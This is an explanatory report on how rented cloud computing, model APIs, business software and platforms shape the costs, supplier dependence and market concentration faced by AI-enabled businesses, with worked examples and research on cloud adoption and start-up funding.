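# How cloud services and digital platforms shape who can build and sell AI products

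## What an AI business rents, and from whom

Cloud services are computing resources and software that a company uses over the internet and pays for by use or by subscription, instead of buying and running them itself. Digital platforms are services that connect businesses with users and set the terms of access, such as app stores, messaging services and office software. The typical AI-enabled business, meaning a company whose product depends on an AI model, rents the model from one company and the computers from another, and reaches its customers through a platform that a third company controls.

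Researchers usually describe these arrangements as a stack of layers or as a supply chain. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) call an organisation upstream when it provides inputs that materially enable another's AI work, and call the recipient downstream. They used a language model to extract relationships among about 9,700 organisations from public documents, and the result looks more like a network than a stack. Google, for instance, rents out computers, trains its own models, and offers OpenAI's models on its cloud. Layers are still the easiest way to start understanding these arrangements, but a single company can occupy several.

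### The layers

Training and running AI models takes specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that perform many calculations at once. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom design the chips, firms such as TSMC and Samsung, mostly in Asia, manufacture them, and server makers such as Dell build them into machines. Data-centre owners buy this hardware outright, but a very small company almost always pays for chips as part of another bill and may never learn which ones it used.

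The next layer is cloud infrastructure, the computing power, storage and networking that a provider rents out from its own data centres. The three largest providers are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, and smaller ones include Oracle, IBM and CoreWeave. Carpinelli and colleagues describe two ways of paying. Under pay-as-you-go, the provider bills AI computing per GPU-hour (or per minute or second) and charges separately for storage and network traffic, all at published prices. Big customers instead negotiate contracts in which they commit to a minimum annual spend and typically get dedicated capacity, support and security assurances that small customers paying published prices do not.

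AI models run on cloud infrastructure. A model developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains a model and sells access to it through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software use another's service. Each answer requires inference, which means running the trained model, and this uses computing power. Developers therefore charge per million tokens, which are fragments of text about the size of a short word. They price input and output separately, and on current price lists output usually costs five times as much. For the newest models, Anthropic's *Pricing* lists rates from $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output on Claude Haiku 5.5, a small fast model, to $8 and $40 on Claude Fable 5.2. Some older models cost more, up to $15 and $75 for Claude Opus 4.1. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same $8 and $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and $2 and $10 for GPT-6.2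 Sol, the same as Anthropic's mid-range Claude Sonnet 5.5. Matching prices could reflect fierce competition or rivals content to follow one another, and the prices alone are not enough to tell which.

A business often gets one bill for both the model and the cloud. AWS resells OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at OpenAI's own price of $10 and $50, and charges 10% more when the customer wants processing kept in one region, according to AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation. A business can also avoid the model developer's API by downloading an open-weight model, whose files anyone can run on computers of their choice. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) contrasts the office-software company Notion, which builds agents on Anthropic's API, with Alibaba's downloadable Qwen models. A firm that runs Qwen on rented GPUs pays by the hour instead of by the token, including for hours when the GPUs are idle.

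Software as a service is finished software that a company pays to use over the internet. AI businesses buy a lot of it, for login, databases, email delivery, error monitoring and billing, and usually pay per employee per month or per unit of use. Alloy's *Subprocessors*, a fairly ordinary example from a software firm, lists twelve suppliers, including AWS for hosting, OpenAI for AI, Stripe for billing, and Datadog and Sentry for monitoring.

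Finally, AI businesses use platforms to reach customers. Some platforms take a commission on sales, some charge for access, and some charge nothing but impose conditions. A cloud provider can also be one of these platforms. Intercom, which sells customer-service software and an AI agent called Fin, hosts Fin on AWS and also offers it in AWS's online marketplace, where it is listed as *Fin Customer Service Suite (Ireland)*.

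### One email and its suppliers

A hypothetical three-person firm sells an assistant that answers customer-service email for small online shops. Its 1,000 users each pay $50 a month. A shopper emails one of the shops to ask where her parcel is.

Her message lands in the shop's mailbox, which Google or Microsoft hosts. The firm can read it only because the shop has given permission and the mailbox provider lets outside software connect. The first supplier the firm depends on is therefore a platform it may not pay at all. The firm's own program, running on a rented server, picks up the message and saves a copy in a rented database. It finds the order and the shop's delivery policy, adds the firm's standing instructions, and sends everything, about 5,000 tokens, through an API to a model developer. That developer may also rent its computing. Carpinelli and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic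 buy the computing they need from cloud providers. A reply of about 500 tokens comes back. An email-delivery company sends it to the shopper, and a monitoring service logs any errors. When the shop's owner signs in to read the day's replies, a login service confirms who she is, and at the end of the month a payment company charges her card and keeps 3%.

Real sellers work much like this but have more suppliers. Intercom's *Subprocessors List* (2026) names fourteen that may handle personal data for customers hosted in the United States. They include AWS for hosting, Mailgun and Sparkpost for email delivery, PlanetScale for database storage, Twilio for text messages and phone calls, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft for AI processing. Sher's *Intercom AI Products*, a guide for customers' legal teams, explains that Intercom can use several models in one product. Intercom reaches Anthropic's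 models both directly and through AWS. It also passes some of its AI suppliers' terms on to its own customers, so a shop owner who uses Intercom can be subject to rules from a company she has never dealt with.

### The monthly accounts

The invented firm's accounts for one month look like this. Every figure is made up.

| | Month | Per user | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $50,000 | $50.00 | 100% |
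| Model use | $15,000 | $15.00 | 30% |
| Cloud hosting | $5,000 | $5.00 | 10% |
| Other services | $2,500 | $2.50 | 5% |
| Card payments | $1,500 | $1.50 | 3% |
| Left over | $26,000 | $26.00 | 52% |

The $26,000 left after paying suppliers has to cover three salaries, advertising and tax. That is just under $8,700 per person before advertising and tax.

Current prices can produce a model bill of that size. At Claude Sonnet 5.5's prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, an email that uses 5,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs 1.5 cents. A million emails a month, or about 33 a day for each user, then cost $15,000. The same emails would cost $60,000 on Claude Fable 5.2, more than the firm's entire revenue. On Claude Haiku 5.5 they would cost $750, which would lift the margin to about 80%, but Haiku may not write good enough replies. Anthropic recommends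 it for jobs like sorting and routing. The firm could also save while staying on Sonnet 5.5. If 4,000 of the 5,000 input tokens are instructions that repeat from one email to the next, Anthropic's discount for reusing stored text would roughly halve the cost per email, before a small storage charge.

A flat subscription can also lose the firm money on its heaviest users. A user with 4,000 emails a month costs $60 in model use but pays $50. Sellers seem to be adjusting. The investment firm ICONIQ's *2026 State of AI Report* (2026), which surveyed more than 300 executives at software companies building AI products, found that the share charging by consumption rose from 35% to 42% in six months. One builder told ICONIQ that an automated workflow budgeted at ten cents a run came to cost more than $1.50 because the software kept retrying and correcting itself.

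The invented firm's 52% margin isn't an outlier. Respondents to a survey by the investor ICONIQ reported an average gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, of 45% on AI products in 2025, and projected 53% for 2026. The respondents have an interest in making optimistic projections, and their companies are probably larger than the invented firm, which has three people. The Information reported that many AI app developers struggle to get anywhere near the 70% or 80% margins of traditional software businesses, partly because model developers can charge so much for each new top model.

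The accounts also show which suppliers can hurt the firm by raising prices. Akimitsu (2026), a study of the industry's supply chain in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses a standard result from production theory. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a small percentage rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ times that percentage. Model use is $15,000 of the firm's $24,000 in supplier costs, so θ is 0.625, and a 10% price rise adds 6.25%, or $1,500. A 50% rise would cut the margin to 37% if the firm changed nothing, while a 50% rise in the price of all the "other services" together would leave it at 49.5%. When θ is close to zero, the danger is losing the input rather than paying more for it. If the login service goes down, for example, nobody can sign in, however little it costs. Akimitsu makes this point about gallium, a metal that is a negligible part of a chip's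 cost but that the chip cannot do without.

### Four tests of opportunity

For a firm like this one, "economic opportunity" can mean four different things, and whether rented services widen or narrow it depends on which one is meant.

To enter the market, an AI firm needs enough money to start and suppliers willing to sell it computing power and a good enough model. A three-person firm that had to build a data centre first would be unable to enter.

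Easy entry can shrink the firm's margin. If rivals with the same suppliers appear and the firm has to cut its price to $35, its card fee falls to $1,050, its other bills stay the same, and it keeps $11,450, a margin of about 33%.

An AI business needs a way to reach customers. An assistant that answers email can't work without access to their mailboxes, and a good product earns nothing if shop owners never come across it.

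An AI business has to be able to survive its suppliers' decisions on price, access and terms, which change often and sometimes in its favor. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a price cut from $10 and $50 to $8 and $40. It also includes an earlier notice that Claude Fable 5 was unavailable, followed by one that access was back. OpenAI has announced that the price of its fastest service on its newest models will rise from three times the standard rate to six times on March 1, 2027. Anthropic by default requires data from its Fable models to be retained for 30 days for safety monitoring, with an exception for eligible customers. A seller that has promised its customers that AI suppliers store nothing, as Sher says Intercom has, would need that exception or a different model.

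### Depending on a supplier, and a supplier with power

A firm depends on a supplier when its product would stop working, or get much worse, without that supplier. A supplier has market power when it can keep its prices above the competitive level, or worsen its terms, without losing so many customers that doing so becomes unprofitable. The email firm depends on its delivery company constantly, but if a dozen others offer the same service and switching takes an afternoon, the delivery company has almost no market power over it.

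The law in several European countries distinguishes economic dependence from everyday dependence. Lexxion's *Re-imagining the Abuse of Economic Dependence in a Digital World* explains that Italian and German provisions treat a business as economically dependent when it has no sufficient and reasonable possibility of switching to another partner. This test is much stricter than everyday dependence, and it concerns one relationship, whereas the usual competition rules on dominance concern a whole market. French law also considers whether the weaker party chose its position or had it imposed, according to a passage that the OECD quotes. The email firm chose its suppliers and has alternatives, so it would probably not qualify. Critics dispute whether such rules belong in competition law because, according to Network Law Review, they exist mainly to protect weaker trading partners, while competition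 law exists to protect competition.

Market shares don't reveal power directly. Akimitsu, who measures concentration at every layer, repeats the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that a high share may just mean an efficient firm has won customers. Cen and colleagues' claim that dependencies create power is compatible with this warning, because it concerns scarce inputs such as computing power and model access. When an input isn't scarce, a dependent customer can switch suppliers.

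A customer who could once have switched AI providers easily may later find it hard to leave. According to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), developers that bundle tools with their models can lock in the firms that build on them, because an application built around one model's quirks is hard to move to another. Freely available models don't remove the problem. Many companies host the same open-weight models, yet *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a measurement study of those hosts, found that some widely offered models got little traffic. It lists migration cost and the testing that users have already done among the things that shape demand. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), a formal model of suppliers that compete with their own customers, assumes a single supplier partly because a business can be tied to one provider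 even in a market that has several. The paper also accepts that a supplier has less reason to harm its customers where they can switch easily.

The email firm's position weakens over time even if the market doesn't change. In its first week it can choose GPT-6.2 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5 at the same price, and neither developer has much power over it. Two years later, it has tuned its instructions to one model and checked thousands of replies, and switching would mean repeating much of that work. Newcomers still give it some protection, because a supplier with one public price can't raise it for locked-in customers without also raising it for people still choosing a supplier. That protection disappears when a decision affects only existing customers. For example, OpenAI has closed fine-tuning, the service that lets a business adapt a model with its own examples, to new users. Businesses that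 already have fine-tuned models can run them until OpenAI retires the underlying models, and newcomers, who can't use the service, have no reason to object when that happens.

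## How concentrated the cloud, model and business software markets are

How much power a supplier has over a firm like the email assistant depends partly on how many other suppliers the firm could have picked. Economists usually start by summarizing market shares in one number. The simplest is the combined share of the three largest firms. Another common one is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of every firm's squared market share in percent. A monopoly has an HHI of 10,000, and a market split equally among ten firms has an HHI of 1,000.

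The HHI squares each firm's market share, so large firms count for much more than small ones. Suppose the three largest firms hold 61% of a market. If they split it 26, 19 and 16, they contribute 1,293 points to the HHI. If one has 55% and the other two have 3% each, they contribute 3,043. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is often easier to picture. US competition agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, which is about five and a half equal firms. Their 2023 guidelines lowered the threshold from the 2,500 set in 2010, as Akimitsu notes. The agencies use the threshold to decide which mergers to examine closely, so customers in a market above it aren't necessarily treated badly.

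### The world cloud market

The market-research firm Synergy Research Group estimated that businesses worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*). It estimated that AWS had 26% of the market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, a combined 61%. Oracle and Alibaba had 4% each, SpaceX 3%, and Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce 2% each. Twelve more firms, including IBM, Huawei and OpenAI, had around 1% each.

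The HHI is about 1,350, which is well below 1,800 and about the same as in a market with seven equal firms. The squares of the top three shares are 676, 361 and 256. Oracle and Alibaba add 32 between them, the four firms with 2% or 3% add 21, and the twelve with 1% add 12, for a total of 1,358. Smaller firms hold the remaining 10% of the market and could add about ten points at most. Synergy rounds shares to whole percentages, which could move the total by up to about 100 points in either direction.

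The top three's combined share has fallen slightly. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put it at 61% in the third quarter of 2023, 62% a year later and 63% a year after that, so the latest quarter reversed two years of slow growth. Akimitsu's HHI of 1,410 for 2025 matches the sum of the squares of the top three's shares that autumn (29, 20 and 13). The same sum is now 1,293. AWS lost three points over the year and Google gained three. Small changes should be read with some caution because all these shares are estimates. For the third quarter of 2025, Omdia's *Global Cloud Infrastructure Spending Hits $102.6 Billion* gave Google 11%, while Synergy estimated the market at $107 billion and gave Google 13%.

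Press reports for neighbouring quarters give higher combined shares. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) put the three leaders' share of enterprise spending on cloud infrastructure at 67%, and CRN's *Global Cloud Market Share Q4 2025; Google Grows, AWS’ Lead Narrows* put it at 68%. In both articles, the individual shares add up to only 63%. Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026) and its *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* give 67% and 68% as shares of public cloud, where many customers share the provider's systems. The $143 billion and $119 billion totals also include hosted private cloud, which a provider runs for a single customer and where the three must have a smaller share. Comparing the 68% with the latest 61% would wrongly suggest that the leaders lost seven points in nine months, when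 they lost about two.

The public-cloud share has also fallen, from 73% in the second quarter of 2024, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Growth Stays Strong in Q2*, to 68% a year later and 67% a year after that. The drop from 73% to 68% may partly reflect changes in how Synergy counts, because the whole-market share rose slightly over much of the same period.

### Where the market begins and ends

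The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found market shares that imply a concentration score far above 1,350. It investigated two kinds of cloud service separately. Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) is raw processing, storage and networking, and platform as a service (PaaS) is the layer of tools on top that customers use to develop and run applications. According to the CMA's *Summary of final decision* (2025), Microsoft and AWS each had between 30% and 40% of IaaS in 2024 across the UK and the European Economic Area, and Google had between 5% and 10%. Microsoft and AWS together contribute 1,800 points if each has 30% and 3,200 if each has 40%, and Google adds between 25 and 100. The IaaS market is therefore above the American threshold wherever the exact shares fall within those ranges.

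PaaS was less concentrated than IaaS in the same region and year. The CMA put Microsoft's share at 20% to 30%, AWS's at 10% to 20%, and Google's at 5% to 10%, which together add between 525 and 1,400 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The CMA didn't find this very reassuring, because the many smaller PaaS providers run on other companies' IaaS and so put limited competitive pressure on those companies.

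These results can all be right because they describe different markets. Defining a market means deciding which products and places to count together, usually by including whatever customers could realistically turn to if their supplier raised its price. GW Competition & Innovation Lab describes cloud services as a mix of products that substitute for each other and products that customers need together, which analysts can divide into narrower markets. As a warning, Akimitsu cites one group of economists who found that, across the wider US economy, national concentration rose between 1990 and 2014 while local concentration fell.

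How concentrated the market looks in Synergy's figures depends on which firms are counted. Seven of the firms in its ranking are Chinese, and a British shop-software company is unlikely to consider most of them. Four others (SpaceX, Anthropic, CoreWeave and OpenAI) sell AI computing or models, which don't help a company that only needs to host a database. The table shows the figures for the third quarter of 2026 recalculated without them.

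| Firms counted | Top three's share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 61% | about 1,360 |
| Without the four AI sellers | 66% | about 1,580 |
| Without the seven Chinese firms | 68% | about 1,650 |
| Without either group | 74% | about 1,960 |

Dropping both groups takes the market from well below 1,800 to above it. This calculation is rough, because AWS, Microsoft and Google also sell a lot of AI services, which a proper calculation would exclude too. Excluding them would probably lower Google's share most, because its cloud is growing fastest of the three.

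The CMA similarly treated IaaS that runs on GPUs and similar chips as a separate market, and found that a customer can't substitute it for ordinary computing. It also found that AI computing was having little effect on competition in the ordinary market, partly because few customers, mostly model developers, were using it. The invented email firm rents an ordinary server and an ordinary database, so if it operates in Europe, the CMA's IaaS figures are probably the better guide to its hosting. They are of little use for understanding its model bill, which is three times as large.

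The CMA also looked beyond market shares. It found that Microsoft and AWS had earned returns well above their cost of capital for several years, that data on capacity and new customers suggested the same leaders would stay in front, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider in a year. As an illustration, it calculated that if prices were 5% higher than in a competitive market, UK customers would overpay by about £500 million a year. Its evidence on actual prices was mixed, with some rising and others falling. The law firm Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments* stresses that cloud has no sole monopoly supplier and that Alibaba, Google, IBM and Oracle are also active. That's true, but on the CMA's figures none of those four had more than 10% of IaaS.

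The CMA's shares are for 2024 and may be out of date, because AI has changed the market since. Worldwide, the combined share of AWS and Microsoft fell from 49% to 45% in the last year. If something similar happened in Britain, each might still have around 30%, which would keep the IaaS market close to or above the 1,800 line. Neither the CMA nor Synergy measured AI businesses' purchases separately. Their figures cover all business customers, most of whom used the cloud long before they used AI.

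### The new sellers

SpaceX and Anthropic entered Synergy's top ten for the first time in the third quarter. SpaceX had bought the AI company xAI earlier in 2026. CoreWeave is the best known of the neoclouds, young companies that mostly rent out GPUs. By Synergy's count, its quarterly revenue grew from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion in two years, and by mid-2026 nine neoclouds were among the forty largest cloud providers.

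Several companies have raised the money to enter IaaS, at least for AI computing, although the CMA argued that the cost of data centres and servers, most of which a firm can't recover if it fails, keeps newcomers out. The three largest providers' share has slipped while newcomers such as CoreWeave grew. Fortune's *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites sold out capacity* (2026) put CoreWeave's backlog, meaning contracts it hasn't yet billed, at $104.2 billion, more than triple the figure a year before.

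It's much less clear that the newcomers are independent rivals to the incumbents. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). That comes to $3.75 billion a quarter, while SpaceX's 3% of the market is worth about $5 billion a quarter. If Synergy counts the payments in full, Anthropic provides roughly three-quarters of SpaceX's cloud revenue, and either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Some spending may also be counted twice in the market total, once when a business pays Anthropic for a model and again when Anthropic pays for the computers.

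Anthropic relies heavily on Amazon and Google for infrastructure, according to IDC (2026), so some of the revenue it appears to take from the market leaders goes back to them in infrastructure fees. CoreWeave also has ties to the leaders. On its *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), it listed Meta and OpenAI among its largest customers and announced its sixth contract with one of the leading cloud providers, which it didn't name. A company that rents CoreWeave's machines to resell them faces little competitive pressure from CoreWeave, except perhaps on the price of the machines.

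More choice of cloud does not mean more choice of chip. Akimitsu reports that one company supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, the processors that AI runs on, and that share alone contributes 7,396 points to the market's HHI. Earlier in the supply chain, TSMC does about 90% of the advanced packaging that joins these processors to their memory, which alone contributes 8,100 points to that market's HHI. IDC observes that Anthropic's SpaceX deal centres on Nvidia's GPUs, even though Amazon and Google both design their own chips. A neocloud that buys from Nvidia can compete with AWS on price and service, but it has little influence over what Nvidia charges.

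Some of the newcomers may not last. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, told Haranas that many will find profitability "a huge challenge" and that he expects consolidation. *Neocloud market set for brutal consolidation, Elon Musk warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Musk, who runs SpaceX, made the same prediction in stronger terms and argued that AI computing companies need outside revenue to survive. He would gain if SpaceX's rivals disappeared, so his view carries less weight than Dinsdale's. But investors had similar worries that month, particularly about the neoclouds' debt, according to The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose*. A small customer that moves to a neocloud for a better price risks having to move again.

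### Counting relationships instead of revenue

Cen and colleagues counted publicly reported ties between organisations, which, unlike calculating market shares, does not require defining a market first. They started with 36 model developers and similar firms, such as OpenAI, Alibaba and Databricks, and ran automated Google searches for each one, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026, using words like "partnership", "investment" and "acquisition". They saved more than 13,000 documents, mostly news articles, press releases and company blogs, and used the language model GPT-5.6 Luna to process each document twice and list every pair of related organisations, with the type and direction of the tie.

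To clean up the raw output, the researchers merged different names for the same organisation, dropped any organisation that appeared fewer than three times, and combined repeated reports of the same tie within a month. That left 37,472 relationships among 4,520 organisations. They then checked a random sample of 50 by hand. Forty-five were right on all five details they checked, one had the wrong status, and four couldn't be checked, for instance because the page was gone.

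The concentration measures cover only established ties between companies, of which there were 3,677. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every company has the same number of ties and 1 when a single company has them all, was 0.835. The best-connected tenth of companies held 80% of the ties. Computing and hardware was the most concentrated area, with a Gini of 0.881 and 85.5% of ties held by the top tenth, followed closely by models. Data was the least concentrated, but still had a Gini of 0.764. Among organisations, Google had the most core ties, which include supply, investment and partnership but exclude others such as regulation and disputes. Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic came next, in that order.

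Some of this pattern may reflect the search method rather than the industry. A document that turns up in a search for OpenAI will usually describe something OpenAI did, so the 36 starting firms were always likely to look like hubs. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage is densest around these firms and that this skews their rankings. They also count relationships, not revenue, so a press release about a minor partnership counts as much as a contract worth billions. Private deals don't appear at all. They think weighting by revenue would probably show more concentration, which seems plausible, since the largest contracts tend to involve the largest firms.

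They also report that concentration has been rising, but the measures disagree. After a dip in 2023, the Gini and the top tenth's share both trended upward to mid-2026. So did the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same HHI, which indicates less concentration. The measures can diverge when many small firms arrive. In a market of ten equal firms, the top tenth is one firm with 10% of the market, and the HHI is 1,000. If ninety tiny firms then take 10% between them, the top tenth becomes ten firms with 90%, even though each of them has lost share, and the HHI falls to about 810. This may explain part of the trend, because the number of companies in the data grew steadily over the same period. For an AI business choosing a supplier, the HHI is more useful than the Gini or the top tenth's share, since it isn't much affected by how many tiny firms exist.

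### Models

The market for models is less concentrated than the cloud when measured by use. Akimitsu took usage shares from OpenRouter, which lets developers send requests to many models through one connection. On July 20, 2026, the largest provider had 19%, no other reached 16%, and the HHI was 1,149, equivalent to nearly nine equal-sized firms. He also measured concentration in releases of frontier models, the most advanced of their time, using data from the research group Epoch AI. The HHI by developer was about 490 across the 164 models released in 2025, equivalent to about twenty equal-sized firms.

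Both numbers probably make the market look more open than it is for many businesses. Developers use OpenRouter largely because it makes changing models easy, so its customers are likely to be the ones most willing to switch. Companies that contract directly with OpenAI or Anthropic don't show up there. OpenRouter's shares also measure usage, so a request to a cheap model counts the same as a request to an expensive one. Chinese open-weight models drew about 66% of activity on OpenRouter in July, yet the specialist model developers named in Synergy's revenue ranking are Anthropic and OpenAI, plus xAI as part of SpaceX. Epoch AI's count is even less like a market share, because it gives a model that hardly anyone uses the same weight as one with millions of users.

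Market definition matters at least as much for models as for the cloud. Dozens of models might be able to sort emails into folders, so a seller of that feature can choose on price. If a product needs one of the three strongest models to work well, and customers split evenly between those three, the HHI of that narrower market is 3,333. The email firm's needs fall somewhere between these two cases, and it may not know where until it has tested the cheaper models on its own customers' messages.

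The United States and China produce nearly all frontier models. Using Epoch AI's data, Akimitsu groups these models by country instead of by company and finds an HHI of about 5,500 for 2026, up from about 3,000 in 2023, although the 2026 figure covers only part of the year. A business that can't use Chinese models, whether because of its customers' policies or its government's, has far fewer models to choose from than OpenRouter's figures imply.

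### Databases, payments and office software

The CMA's findings on business software are mainly about Microsoft. It concluded that Microsoft has significant market power in Windows, Windows Server (a server system), SQL Server (a database), Visual Studio (a programming tool) and productivity suites (office software such as email, documents and spreadsheets). Microsoft has "moderate to high" shares in each, and the CMA found that it has market power because customers are unable or unwilling to switch away. This conclusion was based on the behaviour of ordinary business customers, not AI businesses in particular. These shares also affect the cloud figures, because customers use some of this software far more on Azure than on AWS or Google Cloud. The CMA attributes at least part of that gap to Microsoft's licensing terms.

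SQL Server's share hardly matters to an AI start-up with no existing systems, because it can pick a different database on its first day. Older companies are stuck with SQL Server because they have years of software written for it.

The email firm can choose among payment processors such as Stripe, but the processors all have to connect to the same few card networks. A low HHI among processors would mean that the firm can shop around for better service and a somewhat lower fee. The firm couldn't infer anything from it about the part of the fee that goes to the networks and the banks.

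The firm's customers have already chosen their office software. Their mailboxes are with Microsoft or Google, and they won't move them for a $50 assistant. Even if a dozen companies offered mailboxes on equal terms, the firm would still need access to the ones its customers use. A high share for Microsoft lets the firm reach many customers by building one connection, but it also means that a change in Microsoft's terms would affect many of them at once.

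## How renting computing lowers the cost of starting a business

Renting computing lets a new firm open without buying a server, which was rarely possible before 2006. Until then, a new internet company had to buy servers, networking gear and database software up front, and enough of them to cope if the product took off. In 2006 Amazon began renting out storage and then computing power, in small amounts that customers could raise or lower as demand changed. Renting replaces a fixed cost, which a firm pays whether or not anyone uses the product, with a variable cost that follows use. This matters because most new ventures fail, and those that rent have spent less on equipment when they do.

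### Renting against buying

Suppose a product needs servers that cost $120,000 to buy, or $5,000 a month to rent at the same capacity, and its founders give themselves six months to find customers. If they buy the servers and nobody wants the product, they lose $120,000 minus whatever they can resell the servers for. If they rent, they lose $30,000, or less if a provider gives them cloud credits. Buying would lose them less only if they could resell the servers for more than $90,000, which may be hard for a company closing in a hurry.

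The difference is bigger for an investor who backs many such ventures. If one in ten succeeds, funding ten to find one success costs $1.2 million with bought servers and $300,000 with rented ones.

Renting looks more expensive for the venture that succeeds. After 24 months its rent has matched the purchase price, and it keeps paying $5,000 a month that an owner wouldn't. But an owner does pay for electricity, repairs and someone to look after the machines, so renting actually becomes more expensive later than that. The table's figures are based on the one successful venture running for four years and used servers having no resale value.

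| Plan | Each failure | The success, over four years | All ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy at the start | $120,000 | $120,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Rent throughout | $30,000 | $240,000 | $510,000 |
| Rent for six months, then buy | $30,000 | $150,000 | $420,000 |

Renting first and buying later is the cheapest plan here unless the founders are very confident of success. If the chance of success is p, the expected cost of this plan is $30,000 + $120,000p, which is below the $120,000 cost of buying on day one whenever p is under 75%. Renting for all four years has an expected cost of $30,000 + $210,000p, so it is cheaper than buying on day one only when p is under about 43%.

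Some companies rent computing when they start and buy their own servers once they grow. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018), in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, give the example of Dropbox, a file-storage company that started in 2007. It kept its customers' files on AWS until 2015, then moved them to its own servers because that was cheaper at its size. They conclude that the cloud mainly lowered the cost of early experiments and had little effect on the total cost of computing.

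Lu, Phillips and Yang (2025) disagree in *The Impact of Cloud Computing and AI on Industry Dynamics and Concentration*, arguing that cloud providers' scale makes renting cheaper per unit as well. They cite a survey in which 27 organisations using AWS reported 31% lower infrastructure costs, but those organisations had all chosen AWS, so they were probably the ones it suited. Renting could be cheaper per unit for a small company, whose own servers would sit idle most of the day, and more expensive for Dropbox, which could keep thousands of servers busy.

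### Venture funding after AWS

Cheaper trials should change which start-ups get funded, and Ewens and colleagues give an example. A start-up needs $4 million to reach its second funding round and another $10 million after that, and it will be worth $100 million if everything works. Once it has passed the first stage, it has a 40% chance of passing the second, so it is worth $40 million including the new $10 million, or $30 million without it. An investor who puts in the first $4 million breaks even if the chance of passing the first stage is 4 in 30, about 13%. If the first stage costs only $2 million, the break-even chance falls to about 7%, so start-ups with chances between 7% and 13% become worth funding.

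The example also suggests a way to tell long shots from start-ups that are just worse. A start-up with a 20% chance of passing the first stage becomes five times as valuable when it does, and one with a 10% chance becomes ten times as valuable. If cheaper trials mostly bring in long shots, more start-ups should fail, and the survivors should rise more in value.

To test this, Ewens and colleagues studied 8,961 US start-ups that received their first early-stage venture funding between 2002 and 2010. They compared how start-ups changed after 2005 in industry segments that could use AWS heavily, such as software, media and online retail, and in segments that could not, such as drugs, semiconductors and energy. Economists call this design difference-in-differences.

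First rounds in the cloud-friendly segments shrank by 15% to 27% relative to the others, or roughly $670,000 to $1.3 million. The number of newly funded firms there rose from about 375 a year to over 700. Investors became less likely to take a board seat or to put in more money later, and more of the start-ups failed. Those that raised a second round had gained 15% to 20% more value than comparable firms elsewhere, as the long-shot explanation predicts. Founders were also younger and less likely to have started a company before. Three years after the first round, the surviving firms in both groups had raised about the same total, which suggests that the cloud mostly delayed spending rather than eliminating it.

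In complex technologies, which cloud services affected less, the number of newly funded firms rose from about 350 a year to about 450, but their share of the total fell from 48% to 39%. Ewens and colleagues worry that investors may come to favour ideas that are cheap to test over those such as cancer drugs, where early results take years.

Other changes in those years could have produced some of these results. To check this, Ewens and colleagues dropped firms connected with smartphone apps, left out the financial-crisis year of 2009, and moved the assumed start date by a year either way. The results held in the first two checks and disappeared in the third, as expected if the effect began in 2006. They concede that free open-source software may also have made start-ups cheaper. Their sample contains only companies that raised venture capital, so it can't show what happened to firms that start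 on savings, like the email assistant.

Kenney and Zysman (2019), in *Unicorns, Cheshire cats, and the new dilemmas of entrepreneurial finance*, accept that launching a software company became much cheaper but argue that reaching a dominant position became much more expensive. When entry is easy, many start-ups chase the same market, and the winner is often the one whose investors will fund losses for longest. Firms without such backers have to make a profit to survive, so they can't match the prices of firms selling at a loss. The essay draws on industry data and cases but doesn't test the claim statistically. Its argument is compatible with the finding that total capital raised evened out after three years. Cheap computing helps more firms start, but later funding rounds may still decide which ones survive.

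### Are firms that rent just better firms?

It is harder to show that renting helps a particular firm, because well-run companies may adopt the cloud sooner and would probably have grown faster than others even without it. Ewens and colleagues mostly avoid this problem, which economists call selection, by comparing whole industry segments, whose exposure to AWS no single founder chose. Studies of individual firms have to account for selection directly.

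Jin and McElheran (2025), in *Economies Before Scale*, used confidential US Census Bureau data on more than 26,000 manufacturing plants a year from 2006 to 2014. Plants up to five years old were 4.9% less likely to close if they spent about 2.7 times as much on outsourced IT, which includes cloud services. That is a drop of about 0.7 percentage points from an average exit rate of 14.7%, and the estimate is only weakly significant. Young plants with a similar increase in owned computers were 4.6% more likely to close, while older plants that owned more computers were more likely to survive.

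Jin and McElheran found that young plants gained productivity from outsourced IT in uncertain industries, where plants' use of their capacity varied widely from quarter to quarter, but gained little or nothing in steadier ones. New plants belonging to established companies showed the same gain when they entered an industry that was new to their owner. They found no sign that outsourcing helped firms short of money more than others. These results suggest that being able to stop paying for IT matters more than the lower upfront cost.

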